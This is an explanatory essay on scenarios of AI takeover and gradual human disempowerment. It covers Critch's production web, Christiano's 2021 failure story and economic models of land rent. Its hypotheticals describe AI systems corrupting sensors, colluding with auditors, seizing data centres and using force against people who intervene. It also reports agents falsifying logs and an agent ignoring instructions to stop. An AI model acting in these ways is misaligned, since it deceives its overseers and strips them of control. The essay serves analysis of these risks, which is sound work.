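Farmland is the most plausible loss, because factories, mines and solar panels take up space and a growing machine economy would have a use for flat, accessible ground. The loss of water is less certain. Many data centres use fresh water for cooling and chip factories consume a great deal of it, so the companies in the web would have their own reasons to protect the supply, though they might still divert clean water to industry or pollute what remained. Oxygen makes up about a fifth of the atmosphere, and exhausting it would take industry on a scale far beyond anything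 that exists, so people would almost certainly die of hunger or thirst first.

A shorter route to the same ending doesn't require resources to run out across the whole planet. In version 1d, a DAO's farms feed a large fraction of humanity free of charge. Human farmers, unable to compete with free food, would have had years to quit. If the DAO's robots then stopped planting, or built factories on the fields, people could starve while the world still had plenty of fertile land. Whether this happens depends on who controls the farms and whether anyone can take them back.

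Because the depletion is gradual, people would see it coming as harvests shrank for years. The depletion therefore adds no new reason why people can't act, and it is fatal only if the earlier sentence about the facilities is true.

### What a robust agent-agnostic process is

Critch varied his story to make a point about causes. He defines a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) as one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different moments. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Managers or engineers may lose their jobs first, and banks may adapt or go under, but faster production keeps displacing the slower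 work of humans.

Suppose a government closes the data centre that manages one group of companies. Their customers still want steel and electricity, so rivals take over the contracts, and the web soon produces about as much as before, even though the government succeeded in closing the data centre. If it closes every such data centre in the country, production can move abroad, and in version 1c the country then loses significance. Like the state that falls behind in Christiano's 2019 post, the country keeps its land and police, which become useless only if richer countries can overpower it or if damage from their factories crosses its borders.

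Critch suggests that stopping the whole process may sometimes be easier than stopping one participant. For example, someone walking to a restaurant with a group has to resist the others to skip it alone, but not if they persuade everyone to eat elsewhere. He thinks it makes sense both to give AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he admits that nobody has worked out what level is tolerable in a given industry. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept of the Production Web, described it in a comment as a way to set out a principled relationship between markets and states.

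The idea also applies to armies. In Critch's "flash war", two countries deter each other with systems that detect attacks. In one version, the system retaliates automatically after a false alarm. In another, people decide, but they are under public orders to retaliate and the faulty system gives them false information. Everyone dies in both versions. Human decision-makers are a safeguard only if they have other information and permission to wait.

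Critch's several versions of the story show that it doesn't depend on the order in which jobs disappear. It isn't surprising that they end alike, because he wrote all of them with strong competition throughout and governments that fail to restrain it. Testing whether the process is robust in the way that matters for the levers would require varying what governments do, for example by having the largest economies agree early on a limit. Critch doesn't think such processes are unstoppable or always harmful. He hopes that competition among private regulators, which other researchers have proposed, could become a process that protects society.

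### Where would an aligned firm's shareholders lose?

Christiano raised the main objection in the comments under the post. A steelmaker whose AI chief executive does what its shareholders want would automate fully, trade with the other companies and produce as efficiently as any of them. It would then pay its shareholders, who could spend the money on food, houses or a campaign for clean rivers. Christiano asked at what point the shareholders lose out. Competition explains why firms produce a lot, but not what happens to the proceeds.

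He made the same argument about each stage of the story. An aligned chief executive who saw catastrophe coming would explain it to the board. If food and oxygen were running short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure them as to supply electricity. Since none of this happens in the story, he concluded that its firms are misaligned in the ordinary sense and that the remedy is to solve intent alignment. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, made a similar objection and added that people with aligned systems could ask those systems to work out how to cooperate.

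Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his story, the AI chief executive at first meets regularly with the board to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, and the board tells it to carry on anyway. Every board would like all the others to slow down too, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch noted that antitrust law stands in the way, so the law, which can't stop the web, may also prevent the boards from restraining it together.

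He illustrated the danger of small imperfections by pointing out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The calculation fits a company in which every small error compounds and nobody corrects any of them, but not one whose owners notice after a bad year that their dividends have stopped.

Christiano was not persuaded. He thought it was a textbook case of misalignment for a system to keep its owner content from day to day while drifting ever further from what the owner wants. Another commenter suggested that the two men disagreed about how much work the meetings to check the system would take. If a small team could check the system in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned, and the board has been reckless to cancel the checks. If a check takes much of the effort that went into training the system,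 the technical problem was never solved.

They also disagreed about how much a company gives up by caring for people. Critch expected organisations that only want more resources to outcompete those that also want, say, parents to have good relationships with their children. Christiano thought they would win extremely slowly. He estimated that if people saved 99 per cent of their income on average, someone who saved only 95 per cent would lose about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows in proportion to the income people save, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his case. The example assumes that people save almost everything they earn, which few have ever done, although this would become easier if incomes grew quickly and living standards stayed fixed. It also assumes that courts and police continue to protect savings. Christiano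 accepted this and thought insecure property rights and war were more likely sources of harm.

Critch then argued that the production-minded parts of rival societies would cooperate with one another better than the societies themselves do, because their aims are simpler. Christiano asked for an example. He argued that an American widget maker that shared its methods freely with Chinese competitors would lose money, and he saw no reason for competition to favour such firms. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. Such a deal is ordinary business and doesn't explain how the two industries would overwhelm both countries. The thread ended without agreement on the point.

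Christiano has the stronger argument about version 1a. The companies in that version end up pursuing objectives their owners never chose, and Critch was willing to call them misaligned. Critch's strongest reply is about the boards, because it shows how owners might knowingly give up control a little at a time. Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter, thought the story needs both a technical failure and a failure to coordinate, and would not be very plausible if people largely fixed either one.

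### Why governments might not act sooner

Carl Shulman argued in the same thread that states would step in. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of more than 40 trillion dollars, and China's exceeded 14 trillion. Such powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers didn't lie about a coming catastrophe, they would warn each government that its leaders were going to die. The governments that mattered would be few enough to strike a bargain, and rich enough to accept slower growth while staying ahead of everyone else.

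This is a serious problem for version 1c. Small countries may well loosen their rules to attract the web's business, but it is hard to see why a superpower would have to match them when it could threaten or blockade them. Christiano added that low-tax countries gain on the others very slowly, and that war has historically moved far more wealth. Shulman acknowledged that his argument would fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers' weapons or AI systems before the superpowers could stop them.

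Critch answered that leaders might never see a clear moment to act. Suppose two societies both want to preserve human values, but a group that cares only about efficient business emerges in one. The group grows too gradually to prompt the two governments to meet. By the time it has made its society rich enough to threaten the other, the first society's leaders have little power left to suppress it, and the second society copies the first to keep up. Critch put the chance of such a race ending in human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more. He gave at most about 3 per cent to a takeover by a single power.

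Shulman agreed that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Another commenter compared the two outlooks to nuclear deterrence and climate policy. Governments have avoided a nuclear war that would kill their leaders at once, but have done much worse at preventing slow, shared damage. The production web resembles climate change for most of its course and nuclear war only at the end, when a fight would be hardest to win.

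### Does efficiency defeat control?

Critch's argument depends on the most efficient arrangement winning out in competition, and on that arrangement being one in which people have given up control. A reviewer who admired the post, and assigned it to every researcher he mentored, challenged the first assumption. He wrote that large organisations can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against a company that replaces its staff. He thought more work on the scenarios could deal with most such factors. Inefficiency and customer opposition would slow the web down, giving governments more time to decide what to do.

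*Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, a 2026 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, supports the second claim, though it isn't about the production web. By autonomy he means roughly the ability to survive and carry out one's plans even when others are hostile. Ngo argues that economists tend to ask what pays at the margin, whereas political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. In his example, free trade made goods cheaper for Americans but moved so much manufacturing abroad that most American military supply chains now depend on Chinese production. China also depends on the United States, but less so in industrial and military matters, and Ngo thinks this imbalance has reduced American autonomy.

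Critch's story has a more extreme form of the same imbalance, because people depend on the web's goods but supply nothing it needs. Ngo's distinction also explains why a sensible company would give up the ability to stop its own machines. A night-shift operator who can disconnect a data centre by hand costs money every night and may never have to do it. An accountant looking at ordinary nights would cut the job, even though it is worth keeping for a night when the software doesn't respond.

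Ngo offers his examples as ideas that economic thinkers may be missing, and doesn't claim that any is conclusive. One reader objected that a country could keep its factories by subsidizing them, which would cost less than tariffs. The same objection applies to the night-shift operator, because her wages are tiny compared with the output of an automated grid, and a law could require every utility to employ someone like her. Ngo gives good reason to think that markets left alone will spend too little on keeping control, but governments can spend more, as they already do when they fund armies they hope not to use.

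### From the "ascended economy" to industrial dehumanization

Critch credits the idea of a closed economy to the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who coined the term "ascended economy". In *Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016), he imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots. An automated investment fund then buys the company, and its customers become lorries that carry raw materials for other automated companies. In the simplest case, one company makes mining robots out of steel and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each could go on buying from the other for ever, even if nobody else wanted robots or steel.

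Alexander doubted his own scenario for a reason close to Christiano's later objection. People start the first companies to sell things to people, later companies serve those companies, and tracing the shares back far enough should always lead to human owners. He thought the chain could break only by accident, for instance if a hundred layers of companies each served the one below it slightly wrongly. He also worried about enforcement. If a government banned Uber, someone could write a ride-hailing program that took payment in Bitcoin and rented its own computing power. The police could arrest the programmer, but they would have to arrest every driver and passenger to get rid of the business. This argument applies to software that can run anywhere, but much less to a steelworks.

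Critch developed the question of who is responsible further in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The paper sorts large-scale harms from AI with a decision tree. The first question is whether one identifiable group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If not, the harm falls under "diffusion of responsibility". These harms are awkward for enforcement because courts and police are used to having a defendant. A legislature can still restrict an activity without blaming anyone, as it does when it limits fishing.

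In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), Critch estimated a chance of about 35 per cent that humanity will lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and die out as a result. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all human work. He gave a further 50 per cent to what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which people survive the arrival of AGI but gradually cede the Earth to it, and the last humans die between 2040 and 2050. These are his personal forecasts, and he presents no model that readers could use to check them.

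Critch also changes his answer to Christiano in the 2024 essay. He now says that the AI systems may be perfectly obedient, because some of their owners will accept human extinction. He expects 1 to 10 per cent of people to tolerate an economy that leads to it. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he says that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, perhaps as many as 10 per cent, already feel this way. An aligned firm owned by such a person could join the production web and never pay for anyone's food. This answers Christiano's objection, but it makes it harder to avoid the question of whether the other nine in ten people or more, who would have reason to stop the rest, could do so by force.

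Critch proposes strengthening industries that depend on human customers, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that rich companies have an interest in keeping people alive. He compares this to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who regulate it, but with humanity as the special interest. One commenter asked how people could maintain such rules without economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that keeping some economic or political power over machines is close to what avoiding extinction means. Another commenter noted that the people who hold most of this power today would strongly oppose extinction, and thought it would be harder to get them to agree that it was coming.

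## Christiano's 2021 story: a shutdown that nobody can afford

For most of *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the factories don't need defenses like those in Critch's story, because people could close them at any time but keep deciding that they would lose too much by doing so. By the time they might change their minds, they can't tell what they would be closing.

Engineers in this story train each machine to produce results that people will judge to be good, even in hindsight and with every available sensor and audit, and each machine keeps trying to do that. The word "outer" in the title refers to the assumption that the fault lies in what training rewards, and that the machines don't pick up some other goal along the way. Christiano told readers in the comments that every machine in the story is misaligned, because good-looking results are only a proxy for people being safe and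 happy. He also called this purely outer misalignment one of the least realistic parts of the story.

### The boom and the reason not to stop

At the start of the story, machine-learning systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Automated funds finance huge computing clusters, and robots build them. Chip plants, power stations, roads and solar farms are built at unprecedented speed. Investors don't know whether they are in a bubble, but they can see the solar farms and want a share.

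Defence contractors use the same methods to design drones, and the Pentagon uses them to decide what to buy. American defence officials have no idea what a war would now look like. Their priority is to keep the American boom as fast as China's, because falling even a few years behind might make the United States irrelevant.

Eventually people can no longer follow the designs, so they judge the machines by results. They see that Amazon pays its shareholders and that American cities survive the war games unharmed. Industrial centres grow up in sparsely populated regions, where factories mostly make parts for other factories. Automated contractors build the army, automated procurement systems buy it, and its commanders don't understand it.

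The remote sites probably make land easier to give up. A factory town in a desert displaces few people, and few neighbours are close enough to notice what the lorries bring. Christiano doesn't say who owns or approved these sites, or who operates the solar farms.

A shutdown would still work at this stage. People could scrap the new factories, or leave them idle while experts found out what they were for. But a country that did so alone would have to accept military irrelevance, and its own AI systems can forecast what would happen if it stopped and China didn't. The leaders' main argument against switching off these systems therefore comes from the systems themselves. Christiano calls the forecasts good, so the leaders aren't being foolish in relying on them. Most citizens see little reason to object, since they are getting beautiful new homes and nobody can point to any harm.

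### Safeguards that machines build

The early failures are easy to understand. An AI financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy corrupts the city's communications so that everything looks fine.

People respond sensibly by penalising systems whose fraud comes to light months later, auditing the auditors, and backing up each camera with a hundred others. These fixes train the machines to avoid any harm that somebody will eventually report. A machine can do this either by causing no harm or by preventing any report of it, and for years causing no harm is easier.

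City defences show how this kind of repair passes control to machines. Once drones can attack people without being traced to their owners, every city needs automated defences against theft, kidnapping and extortion. Governments prevent the worst of these crimes with rules that make attacks traceable. The rules rely on more cameras, complicated bookkeeping and complete inventories of everyone who could build a lethal drone. People are safe, but no human understands the system, and other AI systems maintain it. Governments also reject any safeguard that would make the United States less competitive.

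For a time, human and automated watchdogs can explain why some development is dangerous, and people act on their warnings. Later the explanations become too complicated to check. An auditor trained to reassure finds no problem, while one trained to be sceptical always finds a problem it can't demonstrate. People stop reacting to either. They can still visit a factory and take it apart, but they find only robots and components they can't understand. Tracing a part along the supply chain doesn't show them what it is for, so they can't tell whether the factory makes widgets or weapons.

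### From blindness to force

In the end the system for detecting trouble fails, and no report shows it. Machines insert weaknesses into sensors, disrupt communications and destroy cameras too quickly for anyone to notice. They also seize data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news. Their training rewarded good news, and controlling the records lets them supply it for ever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Asked about the survivors, Christiano said the machines would most likely either kill people incidentally while taking over the sensors, or use a negligible share of their resources to keep people alive and happy but powerless.

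For a government that wants to stop one data centre, events run in this order:

| Stage | What people could do | What stops them |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | Cut the power | A rival would pull ahead, and nothing has visibly gone wrong |
| Unable to see | Send inspectors to take the machines apart | Nobody can say what the machines do, and every report is good |
| Overpowered | Nothing that works | Machines hold the building and use force |

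People lose the ability to see what the machines are doing only because they spend years unwilling to stop them, while the machines replace the communications networks, the cameras and most of industry. If a government had closed the factories early, it could still have relied on equipment that people had built and understood.

The final seizure works only if people can't see it coming, because they would have prevented any grab for power that showed up in their forecasts. It also depends on the army having been automated during the boom years, since human soldiers might otherwise retake the data centres. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano said that unless people were really careful, AI systems would come to run most of the militaries that mattered.

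Christiano also describes two variations in which people's inability to see what is happening matters less. If each system cared only about its own training score, it would need to seize only the hardware it ran on. If it sought influence instead, it would need only to stop people from taking back the resources it controlled. He expects failure to come somewhat earlier in both cases and thinks extra cameras would help much less.

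Christiano doesn't say when the off switch stops working. A government that can't tell a widget factory from a weapons factory could still cut the power to both, as long as a human operator worked the breaker. In the story, people can shut everything down at first and later have no control over anything, so in between the operator must have lost her job or her control of the equipment.

### Would an agreement with China be enough?

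A reader asked why the two countries couldn't use AI negotiators to agree on a halt while people still understood the danger. Christiano replied that he didn't think this was infeasible, and that it might be the easiest way to avoid the failure. This is a large concession, because the only disadvantage of a shutdown he describes is the one a country would face if it stopped alone, and a joint halt that both sides trusted would remove it.

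Such a halt would have to come early, while people still understand the boom and each side can count the other's solar farms and chip plants from space. A few years later, neither side could tell whether the other was keeping its promise. The story includes treaties against some of the worst abuses, but the only evidence people have that these work is that nobody is dying. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a further obstacle, that AI agents might exploit loopholes in an agreement, whether or not a state orders them to.

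A halt would also deprive people of the machines' output. Christiano told Filan that it is hard to stop delegating to AI when nothing else does the work comparably well. That makes a halt unpopular, but a country can survive its investors' disapproval more easily than defeat in a war.

Washington and Beijing are a long way from an agreement of this kind. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported in September that they would hold talks by November on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. They also plan a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. An expert quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026) suggested that the channel might be used if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. Another, the former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, thought the September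 summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

In November, after another summit in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that the competition for AI supremacy would continue. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included the understanding.

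The army in Christiano's story could comply fully with this understanding, because its human commanders could approve every operation on the advice of systems they don't understand. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, similarly warned VOA that without clear limits, commanders might come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. Nothing the two governments have announced would slow the building of factories or drones, and Bessent's remarks about keeping America's lead sound much like those of the defence officials in the story.

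### Could anyone check the factories?

AI agents have already tried to deceive the people watching them. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. People found out, as they do with the Ponzi scheme and invented revenue in Christiano's story. The episode is evidence that AI systems may tamper with records, but not that they can do so undetected for years.

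By the middle of the story, more human inspectors wouldn't help much, because inspectors can already get into the factories but don't understand what they find there. Nuclear inspectors can do their job partly because they know what a centrifuge is for. For factory inspectors to have the same advantage, a government would have to forbid designs that humans can't follow. It could also keep a separate network of simple cameras that people build and maintain, which would make the final hijacking harder even if it didn't help inspectors understand the factories.

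Both measures would slow the boom, and governments in the story reject anything that would make them less competitive. Military rivalry is therefore a large part of why people lose sight of what is happening, and it is also why they don't stop. An agreement short of a halt might still be valuable if it let both countries build factories that humans could inspect, without either country falling behind.

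Humans could also have AI systems inform on one another. A reader asked why an inspector AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan to hijack the cameras. Christiano answered that exposure helps only if people can follow the demonstration. To survive exposure, the plan would have to consist of steps that don't look clearly bad to humans even after someone has pointed out every catch. It might use tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or new AI systems designed by other AI systems. He said this was one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his usual view.

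*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against relying on such informers, because AI systems with different goals might still side with one another against people. It compares humanity to a pre-industrial tribe visited by two industrial nations. One reader objected that colonial powers did fight one another, and that local peoples took sides. Christiano doesn't see the AI systems in his story as one team either. They compete constantly, for instance to sell hamburgers for rival chains, but many would do well in a world where humans are deluded.

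The auditors could be useless even without conspiring, because people reward them for alarming findings that people can't check, and so get alarming findings whether or not anything is wrong. An auditor that people could trust would change the story completely. Christiano says that an aligned system would explain to people how the sensors might be corrupted and suggest policies to prevent it. But the story assumes that nobody has built one, despite a huge amount of work by researchers with powerful AI assistants. He thinks it more likely that people and their AI systems would have enough time to solve the problem.

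### Slower progress and less competent people

Christiano made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse in this story than he expects, and he guessed that it sits at about the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations in each respect. He also thinks slower progress would be much less frightening, mainly because people would have more time to solve these problems. It would also help negotiators and inspectors. In the interview with Filan, however, he put the most likely gap between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete at one to five years, which leaves little time to negotiate a treaty and build the means to verify compliance.

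One commenter said the least plausible part of the story is how competent society is. Christiano is also a bit sceptical that people would be so capable and united. He can imagine things going wrong much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud and theft everywhere while the institutions that should correct them collapse. A shutdown might be easier to justify in that case, because widespread theft gives a government an obvious reason to cut the power, whereas the competent society in the story has removed every sign of trouble. But a collapsing government might not be able to get its orders carried out.

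*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, assumes much more human incompetence. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.) The essay argues that most scenarios focus on whether a very intelligent AI could beat a reasonably competent civilisation, and considers instead whether a slightly superhuman AI could do catastrophic harm to one that handles new threats badly. In its central example, AI systems and human sympathisers slowly develop a supervirus and partly document the work on public blogs. Some people object but have no power, and those with power are busy or have decided the concern is overblown.

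Its other examples are just as mundane. A ministry orders a laboratory to switch off its safety filters because they hurt industry, and a company rejects an alignment technique that would raise its costs by 2 per cent. Nobody in these cases fears defeat by China or has lost the ability to see what is happening. People could stop the machines and would be obeyed, but they don't get round to it. The essay explains their failure to intervene without the military rival and years of camera-building that Christiano needs.

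It offers real blunders as evidence. At OpenAI, it reports, a bug reversed a training signal so that a model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could, and the staff were asleep until the training run had finished. The director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory gave an AI agent access to her email, and it began deleting messages and ignored her instructions to stop. She had to run to her computer to halt it. These incidents make carelessness plausible, but they don't establish that governments would ignore deaths. In both cases people noticed the mistake, and the Meta researcher was able to stop the agent.

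A reader of the essay pointed out that incompetence could also hold the machines back, since AI research depends on many things going right. If the systems aren't capable enough to improve themselves rapidly, a disaster might wreck the chip factories or research laboratories but leave many people alive. The reader imagined an internet so full of scams, viruses and faulty code that large-scale AI development stops and people go back to paper. The essay's author and another reader hoped for a near miss to frighten people into taking more care. In Christiano's story no such warning comes, because people have trained their machines to prevent anything that would look like one.

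## Gradual Disempowerment (2025) on the economy: people priced out of land and energy

Christiano's 2021 story ends with machines seizing data centres. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans may instead lose land, energy and raw materials through ordinary sales, because machines could outbid them. This could happen even in a market where everyone honours their contracts.

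### Wages, spending and a cup of coffee

About 60 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) goes to labour, a share that has barely changed in over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. The two figures shouldn't be added together, because much of the money people spend on firms' products is pay they earned from firms.

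The paper's example is coffee. Someone in a rich city can buy a cup whenever she likes because farmers, hauliers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and she can pay for it because somebody finds her own work useful. Nobody has to care about her. People also steer the economy on purpose, by striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work in certain industries, but Kulveit and colleagues think these deliberate acts matter less than the everyday choices of workers and shoppers.

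AI labour could break the link. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and a person using a calculator still had to know which sum to do. AI may take over that judgement as well. Employers would have good reasons to switch. They can copy an AI system but must wait years to train a person, and the minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that apply to human workers have few equivalents for machines. If people think machines will soon do a job, fewer of them train for it, which gives employers even more reason to automate.

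Workers might get little warning. In a simplified model that the paper adapts from simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task. Without wages, most people would lose their main source of spending money. Unless they had another income, producers would shift to making things for whoever could still buy them.

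### From a smaller share to unaffordable necessities

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off and may even grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

"Gradual Disempowerment" allows that people without wages might live on capital they own, government redistribution or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Even then, they would lose the ability to decide what the economy is for. Almost all economic activity might eventually go into building computers and running calculations that no human understands or has any use for.

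In the paper, the most direct route to absolute disempowerment is that people are outbid for resources they need, such as land. Suppose a field grows wheat worth 1,000 a year, and an AI company could earn 5,000 a year by covering it with solar panels. The company can offer 3,000 in rent, which no wheat farmer can match. If it makes the same offer for every field in the district, bread gets more expensive even though the economy is producing more than before.

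Markets might also stop maintaining things that people need. A port has to unload a lot of grain to pay for its cranes, and once humans account for only a little of the trade, its owners may earn more by handling something else. Other goods could be almost free, such as the virtual entertainment and mood-improving drugs that the paper mentions. People might therefore have plenty of entertainment but not enough food.

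The passage on outbidding is only a few sentences long, and it leaves out who owns the land and who receives the rent. A farmer who owned the wheat field could take the 3,000 and buy bread. Whoever owns a scarce resource gains when its price rises, so it isn't obvious that higher prices would hurt people.

### A country with 1,000 plots

Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, work out who gains when machines replace workers. In their basic model, output is

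Y = F(K, H + M),

where K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. H and M are simply added together, which means that an employer doesn't mind which of them does the job. An extra unit of machine labour makes labour more plentiful, so wages fall. It also makes capital scarcer compared with labour, so the return on capital rises.

Korinek and Stiglitz assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles the output. Payments to labour and capital then add up to the whole output. The extra machine is paid what it adds, so existing workers and owners of capital together receive the same amount as before, and the owners gain exactly what the workers lose. The result also holds with land in place of capital. They conclude that a government could in principle tax this windfall and compensate workers without discouraging anyone from producing, because the owners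 did nothing to earn it.

An invented example shows how people could be outbid for land. A country has 1,000 plots and 100 people, who need one plot each. At first, the yearly wage is 10 and a plot rents for 2 a year, so even someone who owns nothing can pay the rent and have 8 left. Automation then cuts the wage to 1, and AI companies looking for sites push the rent up to 20.

If each person owns ten plots, nobody has to leave. Each lives on one plot, rents out the other nine and has 181 a year to spend, compared with 28 before.

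If ten people own all the land and the other 90 each earn 1 but need 20, the 90 are short by 19 each, or 1,710 altogether. A tax of 8.55 per cent on the country's total land rent of 20,000 would cover the gap. Each landlord would pay 171 and keep 1,829.

| Who owns the 1,000 plots | Who can't pay the rent | Total shortfall | Tax on rent that would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 people, ten plots each | Nobody | 0 | None |
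| Ten people, 100 plots each | 90 people, short by 19 each | 1,710 | 8.55% |
| AI-run companies | All 100 people, short by 19 each | 1,900 | 9.5% |

Prices, wages and the amount of land are the same in every row, so higher prices alone don't disempower people. What happens to them depends on who holds title to the land and on whether a state is willing and able to tax the rent and protect the title.

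The tax stays below 9 per cent however high the rent goes, because the 90 landless people need only 90 of the 1,000 plots. The tax depends far more on how much land each person needs. If people needed five plots each, to grow food and generate power as well as to live on, each landless person would be short by 99 and the tax would have to be 44.55 per cent. Farming already takes up a large part of the world's usable land, so the real figure might be nearer to this than to 8.55 per cent.

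The tax in this example covers only the rent, so the 90 have no money left for food. A tax of 12.15 per cent would leave them with 8 each, as before. The example also assumes that every plot is equally good and that nobody hides income, lobbies against the tax or refuses to pay it. The jump in rent is another assumption. Landowners gain 18,000 a year while workers lose only 900, so nearly all the extra rent must come from new production by machines. If the economy didn't grow and landowners gained only what workers lost, the rent would rise to 2.90 and a tax of 5.9 per cent would be enough.

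The example also covers only one year, so it leaves out sales. Someone who owns only the plot she lives on is safe however high rents rise. But at an interest rate of 5 per cent, her plot would sell for 400, and an AI company might offer to buy it every year. If she sold it and lived on the interest, she would have 20 a year, exactly the rent for another plot. If the rent then doubled, she would be 19 short even with her wage. The pressure to sell that worries Kulveit and colleagues could in this way harm people who start out as owners.

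### What people own now

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that the need for workers has so far limited how much owners can gain from accumulating capital. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As capital accumulates, each new piece earns less and each worker becomes more valuable, which has helped to keep capital's share of income in rich countries between 20 and 40 per cent. If robots could do all the work, owners could add labour along with tools, and their share would rise towards 100 per cent.

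Their essay started an argument among economists and bloggers. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) chose two claims to address, including the prediction that labour's share of income will go to zero. He wrote that he kept losing track of the argument because it involves several separate questions, such as how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complained that people in these debates often don't state their key assumptions, or even notice them. The prediction about labour requires machines to replace people in practically everything, because if a few essential jobs still needed humans, those workers could become very well paid.

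Ownership today looks more like the second row of the table than the first. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the invented country where ten people own all the land, the coefficient for land is 0.9. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient well above 0.9 for publicly traded shares and at 0.75 for all wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and about 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022.

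Many people with wealth hold it in a form that AI companies may not want. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Much of a home's value comes from the building or from being close to other people, and neither is much use to a robot factory. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a typical US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A family that owns its house outright avoids the higher rent, which is worth a lot, but it can't expect to grow rich from the house.

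Owning assets can matter more than having skills. In the model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), a low-skilled but wealthy household escapes part of the harm from automation because it receives income from capital and from the savings firms make by replacing workers. A country's households receive only the part of those savings that belongs to domestic owners. Foreign ownership can be large; Trammell and Patel say foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

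Foreign ownership may also grow. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where foreigners own some of the automated industry. In the simulation, their share gradually rises to about 70 per cent of the capital if they reinvest their profits there. If they take all their profits home, their share falls to nothing, but the country's output drops by 25 to 30 per cent. Competition between AI suppliers also reduces foreign ownership, because it lowers the profits that foreigners could reinvest, but it leaves the government with less profit to tax.

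### How scarce will land and energy be?

People can be priced out of land only if it becomes expensive, and so far the evidence of this is weak. Owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of the world's income, and Trammell and Patel see few signs of that share rising. They expect the share to reach 100 per cent eventually, if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but they think it could stay low for a long time. The danger that Gradual Disempowerment describes may therefore come late, after AI systems have taken over most work.

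*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) gives an exact condition for when automation would drive up rents. In its model, people buy one good that automation makes steadily cheaper and another in fixed supply, such as land. Total rent on the fixed good rises with automation if and only if real spending on the automated good falls. For example, households might each spend 60 on manufactured goods and 40 on land. If the goods become cheaper and each household needs to spend only 40 on them, each has 60 to offer for land, and rents rise. If households instead buy so many more goods that each spends 70 on them, each has only 30 left for land, and rents fall.

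Song's condition shows that cheap goods don't necessarily make land expensive. But it deals with what consumers buy, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about companies bidding for land to use in production. Those companies could push rents up even if no household wanted more land.

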